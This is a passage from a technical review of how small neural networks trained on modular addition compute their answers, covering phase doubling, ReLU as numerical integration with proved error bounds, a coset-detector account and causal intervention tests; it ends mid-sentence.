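When a neuron's two input phases are equal, the phase-sum rule makes its output phase twice the input phase. He and colleagues explain how training produces this doubling in networks of squaring neurons that start from small random weights. At first, each neuron's weights contain waves of every frequency. Let m be the mismatch at one frequency, which is twice the input phase minus the output phase. The wave's growth rate depends on cos m, and the speed at which its phases change depends on sin m. The phase changes bring m steadily to zero, and growth speeds up as the wave gets larger. The frequency that starts with the largest weights and the smallest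 mismatch therefore outgrows the others and dominates the neuron. He and colleagues compare this to a lottery because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same pattern for a generalised form of modular addition, in networks where each input has its own phase. In these networks, the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases. However, Memana (2026) shows in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that training a network with one neuron does not always lead to a single frequency.

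### The integral identity

For a given pair (a, b), the pre-activation of a neuron at frequency k is

½[cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)] = cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)

where the ½ is the attention weight. The size of the first cosine can again move outside ReLU, where it becomes the difference factor. Multiplying the rest by the output weight gives the neuron's contribution to the score of c, apart from the heights of its waves:

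ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ)

Yip and colleagues integrate this expression over all phases from −π to π and obtain

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c))

The right-hand side is the score that the Fourier multiplication algorithm requires. A proof takes four steps:

1. Replace φ with θ = w(a+b)/2 + φ. The range is still a full circle, and the output weight becomes cos(2θ + δ), where δ = w(c−a−b) is the angle between c and the correct answer.
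2. ReLU(cos θ) equals cos θ between −π/2 and π/2 and is 0 elsewhere, so only that half of the circle counts.
3. Write cos(2θ + δ) as cos 2θ cos δ − sin 2θ sin δ. The second part integrates to zero, because cos θ sin 2θ has opposite values at θ and −θ.
4. What remains is cos δ times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ, or ½(cos θ + cos 3θ), from −π/2 to π/2. That integral is ½(2 − 2/3) = 2/3.

For pairs where cos(w(a−b)/2) is negative, the wave inside ReLU changes sign, but the integral stays the same.

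The entire result comes from the symmetric half of ReLU, because the linear half again integrates to zero. (An appendix to the paper prints the integrals of the two halves the wrong way round.)

### Neurons as rectangles

A network has finitely many neurons, so it can only approximate the integral. Each neuron corresponds to one rectangle in a row ordered by phase. The rectangle's height is the value of the curve at that neuron's phase. Its width is proportional to the product of the amplitudes of the neuron's input and output waves, scaled so that all the widths add up to 2π. Its area is the neuron's contribution to the score, and the total area approximates the area under the curve. This is numerical integration, also called quadrature.

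Each of the five neurons on the clock face gives a rectangle 2π/5, or 1.257, wide. For 8 + 5 and the answer c = 1, three of the rectangles have height 0 and the other two have heights of 0.694 and −0.131. The total area is 0.707, while the exact integral is 0.667. This is the same 6% error as before, and it comes from approximating the curve with five rectangles.

An earlier workshop version, *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration* (Yip, Agrawal and Gross, 2024), presented this result as overturning the idea that neurons are merely on-off switches that test for features. In this account, a single neuron's activation means little by itself, and the quantity of interest appears only in the weighted sum.

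### What counts as understanding the layer

Anyone can run all 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs through the network to confirm that the neurons produce the right scores. Yip and colleagues regard this check as a baseline that requires no understanding of the network, and they criticize both Nanda's and Zhong's treatments of the MLP on these grounds. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) judge an explanation by the proofs it makes possible, and Yip and colleagues adopt this standard.

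A proof in this sense is a calculation on a network's weights that guarantees a minimum accuracy. Running every input gives the exact accuracy, but it takes the most work and requires no insight. A guarantee of at least 0% requires no calculation but is useless. A good explanation makes it possible to guarantee a useful accuracy with far less calculation than running every input.

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 small transformers that have attention but no MLP. The networks read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They do this by paying far more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. The researchers used different amounts of this explanation in their proofs:

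| Proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Separate the paths through the network and check each one | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention depends on the size of the numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first and loses less than five percentage points. Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was tighter for networks whose weights matched the explanation more closely.

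Proof is a stricter standard than replacing activations with fitted formulas. In a replacement test, the researcher can set the unexplained remainder to a chosen value, such as zero or an average, but a proof has to hold for the worst possible value. Small errors that cancel in practice can then add up in the proof and make its guarantee useless, which Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle to the method.

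Other researchers use the standard to compare explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a way to measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity, regardless of how researchers found the explanation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies it to networks that combine elements of mathematical groups. The paper's explanation gives tighter guarantees with shorter proofs than earlier explanations, which the paper argues were incomplete.

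### The actual errors and the proved bounds

Checking every pair of inputs to the modular addition network requires computing about 1.8 million activations. Yip and colleagues looked for a calculation whose number of steps grows only with the number of neurons plus the modulus.

They split ReLU into its two halves. The linear half needs no integral, because its output is always a function of a plus a function of b, which a table can store. For the symmetric half, the curve is

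|cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)| cos(wc + 2φ)

and its slope never exceeds 2. At a distance d from a neuron's phase, the curve can therefore differ from the height of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2d. Adding up these maximum differences over all rectangles gives an upper bound on the error. The bound depends on the phases and widths but not on a, b or c, so a single calculation covers every input. A further term allows for output phases that are not exactly doubled.

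The next table gives the results for the main model, relative to the average size of the integral. A bound below 1 is better than assuming that the integral is zero.

| Frequency k | Actual error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The actual errors the researchers found by running all inputs are strong evidence that the sum follows the integral. They are also smaller than the irregular spacing of the phases would suggest. With 116 equally weighted neurons at random phases, a typical error would be at least 20%. Training must therefore coordinate the phases and widths in a way that the gaps between neighbours do not show. The proof by He and colleagues gives one example, in which the arrows cancel without needing to be evenly spaced.

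The proved bounds are about 10 to 16 times larger than the actual errors, partly because the method adds up the differences between the curve and the rectangles as if they all had the same sign. Where the curve slopes, it usually lies above the rectangle on one side of the neuron's phase and below it on the other, so most of the difference cancels. Even for 116 equal rectangles, each centred on its neuron's phase, the method would give a bound of about 0.2, although the actual error would be negligible.

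In the trained network, the rectangles' widths also do not match the gaps between phases, so when the rectangles are placed side by side, a neuron's phase can lie outside its own rectangle. Yip and colleagues would prefer to centre each rectangle on its phase and calculate how much the overlaps and holes cancel, but they know of no fast way to do this. At k = 12, imperfect doubling of the output phases accounts for about a quarter of the bound.

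Splitting ReLU is necessary. When Yip and colleagues applied the same method to ReLU as a whole, the bounds ranged from 0.8 to 1.3 times the average size of the integral, so at k = 12 the result was worse than assuming the integral was zero.

These bounds do not guarantee the network's accuracy, because they cover only the symmetric half of neurons with a single frequency. They leave out the neurons' constants, their weaker frequencies and the path that bypasses the MLP. Yip and colleagues leave a bound that includes all these terms to future work.

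### Results from the other networks

In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron's input weights had the same main frequency as its output weights, excluding neurons with a mostly constant input. Another 27 networks had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 neurons. Yip and colleagues ran the remaining tests only on the 100 networks without exceptions.

In 78 of these, doubling the input phase predicted the output phase with an R² above 0.9 at every key frequency. Phases counted as evenly spread if the average gap between them exceeded the standard deviation of the gaps, and 54 networks met this condition. Random phases would meet it roughly half the time, so this result is weak evidence that training spaces the phases evenly.

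The 100 networks have 358 combinations of network and key frequency. In 295 of them (82%), all the measured errors were below 0.1. For those 295, the median proved bound was 0.47 times the average size of the integral, and 99% of the bounds were smaller than that average.

Yip and colleagues conclude that numerical integration appears in most trained models. Their results support this for most frequencies in 100 of the 151 networks. They do not report errors for the other 51, where the mechanism could be less accurate or absent, so 82% is probably too high an estimate for all 151.

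### Why the scores hide the difference factor

The integral predicts that the scores contain the difference factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. When Yip and colleagues fitted the main model's scores with and without this factor, the simpler formula did better:

| Part of the scores | R² without the factor | R² with the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Complete scores | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Contribution from the symmetric half of ReLU | 0.85 | 0.99 |

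Fits of 0.85 and 0.86 are poor for two formulas this similar. The symmetric half behaves as the integral predicts, so something in the linear half must even out the height of the signal.

Yip and colleagues traced this to the doubled-frequency wave. In the main model, a neuron with k = 12 also receives a wave at 24, and one with k = 22 receives a wave at 44, which modulo 59 is the same cosine as 15. With a phase of 2φ plus half a turn and a height of β relative to the main wave, the extra wave adds the following to the pre-activation:

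½β[cos(2wa + 2φ + π) + cos(2wb + 2φ + π)] = −β cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b) + 2φ)

The linear half of ReLU passes on half of this. Multiplying by the output weight cos(wc + 2φ) and integrating over the full circle gives

−½β cos(w(a−b)) ∫ cos(w(a+b) + 2φ) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = −(π/2)β cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c))

The main wave cancels in the linear half because it contains φ while the output weight contains 2φ. The extra wave survives because it contains 2φ as well. In the symmetric half, a small extra wave has almost no effect, since its contributions at θ and half a turn later nearly cancel. The total score for one frequency is therefore approximately

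[(2/3)|cos(w(a−b)/2)| − (π/2)β cos(w(a−b))] cos(w(a+b−c))

On the clock face, the new term separates 7 + 1 from 8 + 2, whose arrows cancel at the main frequency. At twice the frequency, the arrows for 7 and 1 both point at 60 degrees. The extra half turn moves them to 240 degrees, which is 8 o'clock, the correct answer. For 8 + 2, the doubled arrows both point at 120 degrees, and the half turn moves them to 300 degrees, or 10 o'clock.

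This formula also shows how large the extra wave has to be. If the correction is 0.36 times as high as the main signal, the formula without the factor should have an R² of 0.98 and the one with the factor 0.87, close to the measured values. A correction of that size only requires an extra wave about 15% as high as the main wave at the neuron's input, where it would supply about 2% of the variance. The extra wave explains why the scores fit the simpler formula, even though it is small enough to be mistaken for noise.

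The correction can also be written as

−cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c)) = −½[cos(w(2a−c)) + cos(w(2b−c))]

which is a function of a and c plus a function of b and c. It lowers the scores around c = 2a and c = 2b, exactly where the idealised squaring networks of He and colleagues have false peaks.

The calculation treats the two halves of ReLU separately and ignores the neurons' constants. In an appendix, Yip and colleagues apply ReLU to the sum of the main wave, the doubled wave and a constant. They don't solve the resulting integral, but they show that the score is still cos(w(a+b−c)) multiplied by a quantity that does not depend on a+b or c. The score therefore still peaks at the correct answer as long as that quantity is positive.

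Zhong and colleagues found circles at twice the main frequencies in Model A but judged them unimportant for the finished network. Their close fits to the formula with the difference factor are compatible with the later result, because Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, which removes the doubled wave. They also trained with a weight decay of 2, while Yip and colleagues used 0.01. If weight decay shrinks the extra circles, as Zhong and colleagues suspect, the correction should be larger in the later networks. Training otherwise identical networks with each setting would test this explanation.

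The regressions also show that scores without a difference factor are not enough to conclude that attention did the multiplying or that each neuron's inputs had different phases.

### Limits and extensions

Yip and colleagues studied only networks with constant attention and ReLU. With trained attention, the neurons' input can already contain products, and a single phase may no longer describe each neuron. *On the geometry and topology of representations* hypothesizes that networks with constant and trained attention approximate the same map, from a pair of angles to their sum, and differ only in the intermediate steps. If so, some version of the integral might also apply to trained attention. The paper does not derive error bounds.

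The argument from the appendix still applies to GELU neurons with evenly spread phases, so the scores would again peak at the correct answer. But doubling GELU's input does not exactly double its output, so the difference factor cannot be moved outside the function. The curve that the rectangles approximate would then change shape with a−b, and a bound would have to hold for every shape.

Applying the method elsewhere requires a single quantity, like the phase, that puts the neurons in order. Each neuron's weight must also roughly match its distance from its neighbours, and the contributions must change smoothly from one neuron to the next. In modular addition, the researchers found the order of the neurons by hand. They describe the approach as highly labour-intensive and say it needs automated tools before it can have any practical use.

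Later studies have extended parts of the account, but none appears to have tightened the bounds for trained ReLU networks. He and colleagues prove exact cancellation with finitely many neurons, but only for squaring activations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* plots the phases of 14 neurons at frequency 21 and suggests that a realistic bound on the number of neurons a frequency needs probably requires understanding how these phases are arranged.

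*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) applies the proof standard to MLP layers more generally. It describes them with crosscoders, which break a network's activations down into separate features. The simplified layer in its proofs includes only the dominant feature at each neuron, and the effect of all other features becomes an explicit error term. If the main wave and the doubled wave counted as separate features, the doubled wave in Yip and colleagues' networks would be part of the error term, even though it strengthens the signal for the pairs where the main wave fails.

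## The view that neurons detect sets of inputs instead of multiplying

The integral explains the neurons' combined output, but not much about what one neuron's activation means. Another account treats each neuron as a detector that is active when a and b are both near certain evenly spaced values. When active, the neuron raises the scores of the answers that those values add up to. McCracken and colleagues develop this view in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* and argue that it covers all the earlier accounts.

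### One neuron, two descriptions

Take addition modulo 66 and a neuron with frequency 11, so that w is 60 degrees. Suppose its activation is

ReLU[cos(60°(a−1)) + cos(60°(b−2))]

and its output weight for answer c is cos(60°(c−3)), as the phase-sum rule requires. Both input waves repeat every six numbers, so only the remainders of a and b after division by 6 matter. The wave in a peaks at 1, 7, 13 and so on up to 61, and the wave in b peaks at 2, 8, 14 and so on up to 62. When both are at a peak, a+b leaves a remainder of 3. The output weights give the largest boost to exactly the answers with that remainder: 3, 9, 15 and so on up to 63.

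| a | b | Wave in a | Wave in b | Activation | a+b | Output weight for a+b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 33 | 1 |
| 14 | 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 34 | 0.5 |
| 14 | 19 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 33 | 1 |
| 14 | 21 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 35 | −0.5 |
| 13 | 22 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 35 | −0.5 |
| 16 | 23 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 39 | 1 |

This neuron is an imprecise detector. It is active for 13 of the 36 combinations of remainders. In four of the 13, one of the inputs is outside the range where its wave is positive, as with 13 + 22. In six of the 13, the neuron lowers the score of the correct answer, as with 14 + 21. It is also inactive for 16 + 23, although 39 is one of the answers whose scores it raises most. The detection works only on average, in that 71% of the neuron's total activation comes from pairs for which it raises the correct answer's score.

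In the multiplication reading, the same neuron contains a product of its two waves, and half of that product is a wave in a+b. Averaging the activation over all pairs with the same remainder of a+b isolates the part that depends on the sum:

| Remainder of a+b | Average activation | Constant plus wave in a+b |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.500 | 0.528 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
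| 0 | 0 | 0.111 |

The last column is 0.389 + 0.278 cos(60°(a+b−3)). The expansion of ReLU gives similar coefficients, 0.405 and 0.270, for evenly spread angles. The neuron's stronger response to certain sums, which makes it look like a detector, is therefore the same property as the angle-sum term in the multiplication view.

### What an approximate coset is

The numbers 1, 7, 13, …, 61 form a coset, a set of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by a divisor of the modulus. The neuron treats all members of a coset identically. This works only when the frequency and the modulus have a common factor, and a prime modulus such as 67 has no common factor with any of the frequencies.

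With frequency 11 and modulus 67, the wave in a barely changes when a moves by 6. Starting from its peak at a = 1, it takes the values 1, 0.996, 0.982 and 0.961 at 1, 7, 13 and 19. It stays positive for 16 steps in each direction, which covers 33 numbers including the peak. McCracken and colleagues call a run of numbers like this an approximate coset. It consists of a centre and the numbers reached by stepping forwards and backwards by the amount that turns the wave through the smallest possible angle, here 1/67 of a turn. The neuron receives similar inputs from numbers a few steps apart, even if they are far apart on the number line. If the frequency and modulus share a factor, the run is made up of whole cosets instead of single numbers.

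Their Theorem 4.4 assumes neurons whose input and output weights are cosines of a single frequency and obey the phase-sum rule. It states that such a neuron in the first layer is active on an approximate coset containing the correct answer, because its input is concentrated on approximate cosets containing a and b. If a is m steps from the peak of its wave and b is n steps from the peak of its own, then a+b is m+n steps from the peak of the output weights. When m and n are small, the neuron is strongly active and strongly supports the correct answer. Neurons in later layers receive weighted sums of these activations, so the theorem describes them as responding to combinations of approximate cosets.

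The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that any sinusoidal neuron satisfies it. The definition sets no useful limit on the number of steps, so an approximate coset can include every number, as in the example modulo 67, where the neuron is active to some degree for all 67 values of a when b = 2. The claim that neurons are active only on approximate cosets therefore rules out little. The cosine already gives the informative part, which is how strongly the neuron responds at each distance from the peak.

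McCracken and colleagues say that their account helps explain how ReLU produces waves in a+b, a question earlier work had left open. It shows why the activation should tend to be higher for certain sums, but it does not give the size of the resulting wave or show that the neuron's other terms cancel.

### The approximate Chinese remainder algorithm

The Chinese remainder theorem states that a number's remainders for several divisors with no common factors determine the number modulo their product. Since 66 = 6 × 11, an answer's remainders modulo 6 and 11 identify it modulo 66. For 13 + 20, the remainder modulo 6 is 3, so the possible answers are 3, 9, 15, …, 63. The remainder modulo 11 is 0, which allows only 0, 11, 22, 33, 44 and 55. Only 33 is in both sets.

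A network could find the first remainder with neurons of frequency 11 and the second with neurons of frequency 6. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use the same approach when the modulus has no suitable factors. Each frequency supports an approximate coset of answers, with the most support at its centre, and adding the support from several frequencies singles out one answer. They call this algorithm the approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

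They also estimate how many frequencies the plan needs. For m frequencies chosen at random, they model the score of c as the sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) over those frequencies. A wrong answer scores nearly as high as the correct one only if it lies close to the peak at every frequency. Each additional frequency makes this much less likely, so m needs to grow only with the logarithm of P. Their condition is

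m > [2 ln P − 2 ln(2−2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

where ρ is the desired probability of success and δm is the desired lead of the correct answer. For ρ = ½ and δ ≈ 0.156, this simplifies to m > ln P, or 4.7 for P = 113. The main transformer of Nanda and colleagues used five frequencies. The derivation replaces the cosine with a parabola, which is inaccurate far from the peak, so it is better read as an estimate than as a guarantee.

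This derivation starts with the score formula from the Fourier multiplication algorithm. The detector account relies on the multiplication account's assumption that each group of neurons produces cos(w(a+b−c)), and adds a result about how many groups a network needs. Unlike the cancellation argument, it gives no useful estimate of the number of neurons per group.

### Measurements across architectures and depths

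McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers, with and without attention. They fitted waves to the neurons' pre-activations, replaced the pre-activations with the fits and checked whether accuracy stayed at 100%. They repeated this for many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, with ten random starts each, and counted a combination as a success only if all ten networks passed.

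In the first layer, the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* was enough for most combinations in every architecture. In networks without attention, sums of such waves were also enough in later layers. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in *a*+*b*. Unlike replacing activations, replacing the neurons' inputs with these waves leaves ReLU to create the products, because the fitted first-layer inputs contain none.

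The number of frequencies a network used grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, for moduli up to 4,999 in networks without attention and up to 4,013 in transformers. Networks with a single hidden layer and no embedding table instead used every available frequency. Adding an embedding table or another layer reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

Networks trained modulo 66 favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, in all architectures, as one might expect if networks approximate the Chinese remainder theorem. But in 100,000 networks without attention trained modulo 91 (7 × 13), all frequencies appeared about equally often, as they did for the prime modulus 89. McCracken and colleagues say this lack of preference led them to define approximate cosets.

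Networks trained on addition modulo 66 also used fewer neurons for frequencies 22 and 33 than for others. This fits the detector account, but multiplication could also explain it. At frequency 33, each wave takes only two values of opposite sign, so ReLU can multiply the waves exactly, as it does with square waves, and the network needs fewer neurons to cancel errors.

### The claim that there is only one algorithm

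McCracken and colleagues present the approximate Chinese remainder algorithm as a template that allows different implementations, just as a search procedure can use either a list or a queue. In this sense, the Clock, the Pizza and Gromov's network are all versions of one algorithm. In the 2025 workshop paper *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues go further and argue that networks with constant attention and networks with trained attention represent the inputs in geometrically equivalent ways.

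*On the geometry and topology of representations* supports this with a theorem about neurons that add a wave in a to a wave in b. If the two waves have equal phases in every neuron, the pre-activations of a frequency group lie on a two-dimensional disc. If the phases vary independently, the pre-activations lie on a torus (a doughnut-shaped surface) in four-dimensional space. The disc is a flattened version of the torus, so the paper treats both as members of one family.

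Whether this resolves the disagreement with Zhong and colleagues, who described the Clock and the Pizza as qualitatively different algorithms, depends on the level of description. All these networks combine a few frequencies into a score that peaks at a+b. But flattening the torus merges all exactly opposite pairs, as the difference factor implies, so a template that ignores this merging cannot predict which pairs are hard for a network.

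The workshop paper also contrasts its fits with those of Nanda and colleagues, who described neurons with products of waves instead of single waves. Much of this contrast arises because the newer fits describe the input to ReLU, while the older ones describe its output. Both can be correct for the same neuron, because ReLU adds products of waves to the single waves that enter it.

### Where the two readings would differ

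For sinusoidal weights and a given constant, the detector and the approximate multiplier are the same function, so measuring such a neuron cannot provide evidence for one description over the other. One description may still fit better than the other when the neuron's constant, weights, activation function or position in the network changes.

With a large negative constant of −1.5, the example neuron modulo 66 is a perfect detector, active only when a leaves a remainder of 1 and b leaves a remainder of 2. The nine-term formula of single waves and products at one frequency explains 23% of its variance, and would still explain less than half for a prime modulus such as 113. Yet that formula closely fitted most neurons in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, so those neurons are not sharp detectors. Even the perfect detector multiplies in a different sense, because it computes the product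 of the two matches if 1 stands for a match and 0 for no match.

McCracken and colleagues use constants in this way to sketch an exact Chinese remainder network, with one neuron for each coset of answers. For remainders after division by 6, six neurons are enough if their inputs are already waves in a+b. A neuron that adds a wave in a to a wave in b can detect only one combination of a's remainder and b's remainder, so the first layer would need 36 neurons.

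On the detector view, neurons in later layers can respond to any combination of approximate cosets, so the view predicts little about them. The multiplication view can show where the products used for the answer form. The networks without attention stayed accurate when their last hidden layer received only single waves, so that layer's ReLU alone could supply the necessary products. In transformers, the later layers already received waves in a+b, which an earlier step must have produced.

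Swaroop's square-wave weights fit both readings equally well, because a ReLU neuron with such inputs is an exact detector whose output also contains the exact product. A network trained modulo 91 gives better evidence for the detector reading. In it, McCracken and colleagues found a group of four neurons that each mixed frequencies 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42. These are all multiples of 7, so the mixture depends only on each input's remainder after division by 13. A set of remainders describes this more simply than a list of products at six frequencies. However, removing all four neurons barely affected accuracy.

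**Removing the linear half of ReLU.** When He and colleagues replaced ReLU with |x| in a trained network, accuracy stayed at 100%. With |x|, the example neuron responds as strongly to remainders 4 and 5, where both waves are lowest, as to 1 and 2, where both are highest, so it no longer detects inputs near particular values. If neurons multiply, the network should still work, because the product comes entirely from |x|/2. The result is also consistent with neurons detecting sets of inputs, since 4 + 5 and 1 + 2 leave the same remainder, but only if each neuron's set also includes the opposite values.

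### What each reading is good for

The detector view describes a single neuron better, because the product is only a small part of the neuron's output. Saying "this neuron is most active when a is near 1, 7 or 13 and b is near 2, 8 or 14" describes more of its behaviour than calling it a multiplier.

The output receives a weighted sum over a group of neurons, and the multiplication view describes this sum more exactly. It provides a formula for the shape and height of the score, the phases that make the unwanted terms cancel, and the error that remains with finitely many neurons. Yip and colleagues could calculate error bounds because they had such a formula, which overlapping sets of supported answers do not provide. Even the unified account in *On the geometry and topology of representations* uses the products of the Fourier multiplication algorithm to define the shared map from two angles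 to their sum.

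## Why this step was specified and tested less than the others

The MLP layer receives waves in a and b and must output waves in a+b, whether one calls its neurons detectors or multipliers. Nanda and colleagues were much less exact about this step than about the stages before and after it.

### The three stages side by side

The table covers their main transformer:

| | Waves | Products | Read-off |
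|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | cos(wa), sin(wa) and the same for b | cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) from four products | cos(w(a+b−c)), summed over key frequencies |
| Can a researcher read it from the weights? | Yes, the embedding table has only six sizeable frequencies | Partly for attention, not for the neurons | Yes, ten directions reproduce the neuron-logit map to within 0.55% |
| Direct test | Fourier transform of the embedding table | Replacing neurons' outputs with formulas fitted to those outputs | Replacing all scores with a sum of five fitted waves |
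| Left free | Heights and phases, and the purpose of the sixth frequency | The shares of attention and ReLU, the neurons' phases and constants, and whether separate products exist | One height per frequency |

The description of the read-off has only five adjustable numbers, the fitted heights. They explain 95% of the variance in the network's roughly 1.4 million scores (113 for each of 12,769 pairs), and replacing the network's scores with the fitted ones lowers the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. For the middle stage, Nanda and colleagues fitted nine coefficients to each of 433 neurons, or 3,897 numbers, and no rule connects these coefficients to the neurons' input weights.

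Part of the first stage is also unexplained. The embedding table contains a sixth frequency, 31, for which Nanda found no group of neurons, and in 2022 he wrote that he did not know why. Modulo 113, frequency 31 gives the same cosine as 82, which is twice the key frequency 41. In networks with constant attention, Yip and colleagues found that a wave at twice the main frequency evens out the signal. If frequency 31 does the same here, it would help explain why the angle-sum terms at k = 41 are so clean, but it would not explain those at k = 14. The match could also be a coincidence. Five of the 51 other frequencies are doubles of a key frequency, so a randomly chosen one would match about one time in ten.

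### Why the middle stage lagged

Researchers write the algorithm in terms of waves, which suits its linear stages. A weight matrix rewritten in waves is still a matrix, and each entry gives the effect of one wave. ReLU, however, acts on a neuron's total input for one pair of numbers at a time. To find the waves in its output, a researcher has to convert the incoming waves into values for all pairs, apply ReLU to each value and convert the results back, as Nanda described in 2022. No single weight gives the size of a product, because that size depends on everything else that enters the neuron, including its constant.

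Products can also come from attention, and separating the two sources is difficult. Nanda published the fitted formula of one neuron in 2022. It works at k = 42, and its product terms are

36[cos(wa)sin(wb) + sin(wa)cos(wb)] − 10 cos(wa)cos(wb) + 38 sin(wa)sin(wb)

The product-to-sum identities turn this into a wave in a+b with a height of 43 and a wave in a−b with a height of 14. The phase of the a+b wave is within two degrees of twice the neuron's input phase, as the ReLU account predicts. But the two heights would be equal, whatever the neuron's constant, if ReLU had received only one wave in a and one in b. They differ, so the neuron's input probably already contained products from attention.

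That is surprising at k = 42, where the products of heads 1 and 3 should cancel. But Nanda and colleagues plotted the size of each wave in the heads' value vectors, not its direction, so the cancellation may be less complete than they assumed.

Even when ReLU does all the multiplying, the products are spread across many neurons. If both inputs enter a neuron with phase φ, its product terms are proportional to

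cos²φ cos(wa)cos(wb) + sin²φ sin(wa)sin(wb) − sin φ cos φ [sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)]

The embedding table has a direction for cos(wa), and the neuron-logit map has a list of weights for cos(wc). But only neurons with a phase of 0° or 180° contain cos(wa)cos(wb) without the other products, and even these contain linear terms that other neurons have to cancel. Some of the four products may not exist separately. If swapping a and b leaves every internal quantity in the network unchanged, the network can't form sin(wa)cos(wb) alone, because the swap turns it into cos(wa)sin(wb). It can form only the sum of the two.

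Good results also reduced the incentive to look further. Replacing the neurons with their formulas barely changed the loss, and keeping only the waves in a+b lowered the loss. In 2022, Nanda took a similar replacement as confirmation that the unexplained tenth of the neurons' variance was noise, so later researchers could treat the question as settled. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports causal tests on a network that compares two numbers. Replacing one number's internal representation with another's changed the output as predicted in 96% of cases. For modular addition, the researchers cited the earlier work and checked only whether the expected waves were present.

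### "Fully reverse engineered" or a black box?

In 2022, Nanda wrote that he felt "pretty confident that I have fully reverse engineered this network". In the same text, he called the details of how the network multiplies the waves "highly convoluted" and left them to the appendices of a notebook. The 2023 paper also describes the algorithm as fully reverse engineered.

Yip and colleagues disagreed in 2024, writing that even in this classic toy setting "the MLP layer is treated as a black box", because earlier work had not explained how the layer turns its inputs into its outputs.

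In Nanda's defence, the 2023 paper's claim is about the algorithm, and an algorithm can be correct even if nobody knows how each operation works. He had also shown in 2022 that the output of ReLU applied to two waves contains a product, and the paper analyses how attention forms products. In a later review of his work, he still considered the network reverse engineered but acknowledged that some details remained unclear.

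The criticism is fair about the neurons, because the 2023 paper does not derive the angle-sum terms from the neurons' input weights. "Fully" therefore describes the researchers' knowledge of the algorithm better than their knowledge of the network. But Yip and colleagues did not close this gap for Nanda's transformer, because their integral applies to transformers with constant attention. Nobody appears to have published a comparable derivation for the MLP layer of Nanda's transformer.

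### Testing a step by transplanting a value

A more direct test treats an algorithm as a causal model, a set of variables and rules for how each one determines the next. The researcher runs the network on a base input and on a source input, then copies one internal quantity from the source run into the base run. If the network follows the causal model, its answer should change exactly as the model predicts. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls this an interchange intervention and gives activation patching and resampling ablation as other names. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) measures success as the proportion of these swaps in which the network and the causal model give the same output. For quantities spread over many neurons, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines a distributed version of the method.

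Removing a quantity is a weaker test because it shows only that the network needs something in that place. For example, in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained transformers similar to Nanda's to add modulo 113 in two "languages" that had separate symbols for the same numbers. At the end of the network, the two languages stored their answers in almost the same eight directions, and removing one language's directions lowered accuracy in the other by 99 percentage points. Yet when the researchers read one language's answers through the other's output symbols, only 1.1% were right, compared with 0.9% by chance. The languages assigned different numbers to the directions they shared, which the removal test alone could not have revealed.

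### Two models with the same answers

Nanda and colleagues' account can be written as a causal model in which the network forms four products, subtracts one from another to get cos(w(a+b)), and adds the other two to get sin(w(a+b)). A rival model gets the same two terms without forming separate products. Zhong and colleagues' calculation, which uses absolute values, approximates this rival, except that its result includes a factor that depends on a − b.

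Both models give the same answer for every pair, so we can't distinguish them by accuracy. We also can't distinguish them by transplanting the ten directions that the neuron-logit map reads, which tests only the angle-sum terms. For example, with 8 + 5 on the clock face as the base and 0 + 3 as the source, both models predict that the answer changes from 1 to 3.

A test of the products would have to change cos(wa)cos(wb) without changing sin(wa)sin(wb). Making this change in the formulas fitted to the neurons' outputs would show nothing new. Everything after the neurons is linear, so changing one fitted product changes the scores by a predictable amount, however the network produced the activations. The fitted products can also be written as a wave in a+b and a wave in a−b, and the fit doesn't favor either description.

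The researcher would instead have to find a part of the network that might hold one product, and transplant that part's actual output. One candidate is a pair of ReLU neurons with input phases of 0° and 180°. Together they output the absolute value of cos(wa) + cos(wb), which tends to be higher when the product is higher but is not the same quantity. Two source inputs can distinguish them. The product cos(wa)cos(wb) is 0 for both 0 + 3 and 3 + 3, but the absolute value is 1 for 0 + 3 and 0 for 3 + 3. Transplanting from each source into 8 + 5 should give these answers:

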